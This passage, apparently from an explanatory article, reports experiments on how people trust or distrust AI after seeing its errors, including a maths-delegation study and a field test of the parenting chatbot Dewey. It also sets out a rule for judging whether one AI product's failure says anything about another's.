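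They tested this with 117 people, who assigned 60 maths problems to either a human or an AI and saw after each one whether the answer was right. Humans solved 78 per cent of the grade-school problems and 23 per cent of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of each. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind.

The best choice was to give the AI only the high-school problems, for an expected 14.4 right answers out of 20. Using the AI for everything would give 13.2, and using humans for everything 10.1. When the AI had a name, Morgan, and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34 per cent of participants used it for everything and 55 per cent made the best choice. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15 per cent used it for everything and 73 per cent made the best choice.

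Here people generalised too much from the AI's successes, so the same habit can lead to too much trust as well as too little. The drop in people using the AI for everything is better supported than the finding on the best choice, because an earlier sample of 309 people, who did not see the school-level labels, showed only the drop. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample misjudged which problems were harder for humans.

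### Useless answers about parenting

Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions on the website ParentData. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install it, or on brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the mistake about installation.

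The researchers found pairs of real conversations in which users had asked the same question in different words and got useless answers. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless but one as much more reasonable. The researchers then showed 905 parents and expectant parents either the more reasonable answers or the less reasonable ones.

| | Reasonable errors | Unreasonable errors |
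|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to Dewey instead of parenting articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used Dewey after the experiment | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Trust in Dewey also fell 75 per cent further after the unreasonable errors. The figures for later use are less reliable because they amount to only about 15 and 6 people.

Both kinds of error came from the same chatbot, and parents had rated a large majority of its answers as highly useful. Those put off by its stranger mistakes may therefore have missed out on good advice. Their reasoning may still have been sound, because they didn't know how accurate Dewey was, and among unfamiliar chatbots, the ones that confuse car seats with baby food may well be worse on average. To show a bias, the researchers would need to know whether chatbots that make stranger mistakes give fewer useful answers.

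### When generalising from one failure is justified

A failure in one AI product is good evidence about another if the same thing could go wrong in both. Many products run on the same underlying model, and others share a contractor or a set of training data. A buyer can allow for this with a simple rule:

new estimate = usual failure rate + s × (failure rate with the fault − usual failure rate)

Here s is the chance that the other product has the same fault. To find it, the buyer multiplies three chances: that a particular component caused the failure, that the other product uses that component, and that the fault matters for the other product's job.

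Suppose the manager expects 2 per cent of a scheduling tool's rosters to contain a serious mistake, or 20 per cent if the tool has the chatbot's fault. He thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the chatbot's language model, rather than the company's instructions, caused the false refund promises. These and the other figures in the table are made up.

| Scheduling tool | Chance the model caused the failure | Chance the tool uses the model | Chance the fault matters | s | New estimate |
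|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains no language model | 0.5 | 0 | – | 0 | 2% |
| Maker won't say what it contains | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.8% |
| Uses the same model to write rosters | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 9.2% |

If the tool contains no language model, the chatbot story gives him almost no reason to reject it. If the tool uses the same model to write rosters, he should expect more than four times as many serious mistakes as before. He could improve his estimate by asking which model the tool uses and whether the model's developer has fixed the fault.

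By this rule, people should often generalise more between algorithms than between people, because two offices can run copies of the same faulty program but employ different clerks. Longoni and colleagues argue that government systems are unlikely to be similar, because agencies either hire various contractors or build their own systems. Their participants didn't know this unless they were told, and those told that the algorithms differed expected fewer failures, consistent with the rule.

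Longoni and colleagues' subtitle says that people "overgeneralize" AI failures. Their studies show that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's, but not that they generalise too much. Showing that they do would require data on how often one state's system fails when another's does, and ratings that researchers could compare with those rates.

Longoni and colleagues give the example of Best Buy, an electronics retailer that hired The Retail Equation, whose algorithm wrongly banned many customers from returning goods. They cite the resulting lawsuit, which also named other retailers, as a sign that one company's faulty AI can harm others. But the headline of the news report they cite refers to a software provider the chains shared, so customers of the other chains had good reason to expect the same problem.

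People can also generalise too little. A customer who gives up on one company's AI assistant after a bad error may switch to a rival that runs on the same model. If the model caused the error, the new assistant has the same fault.
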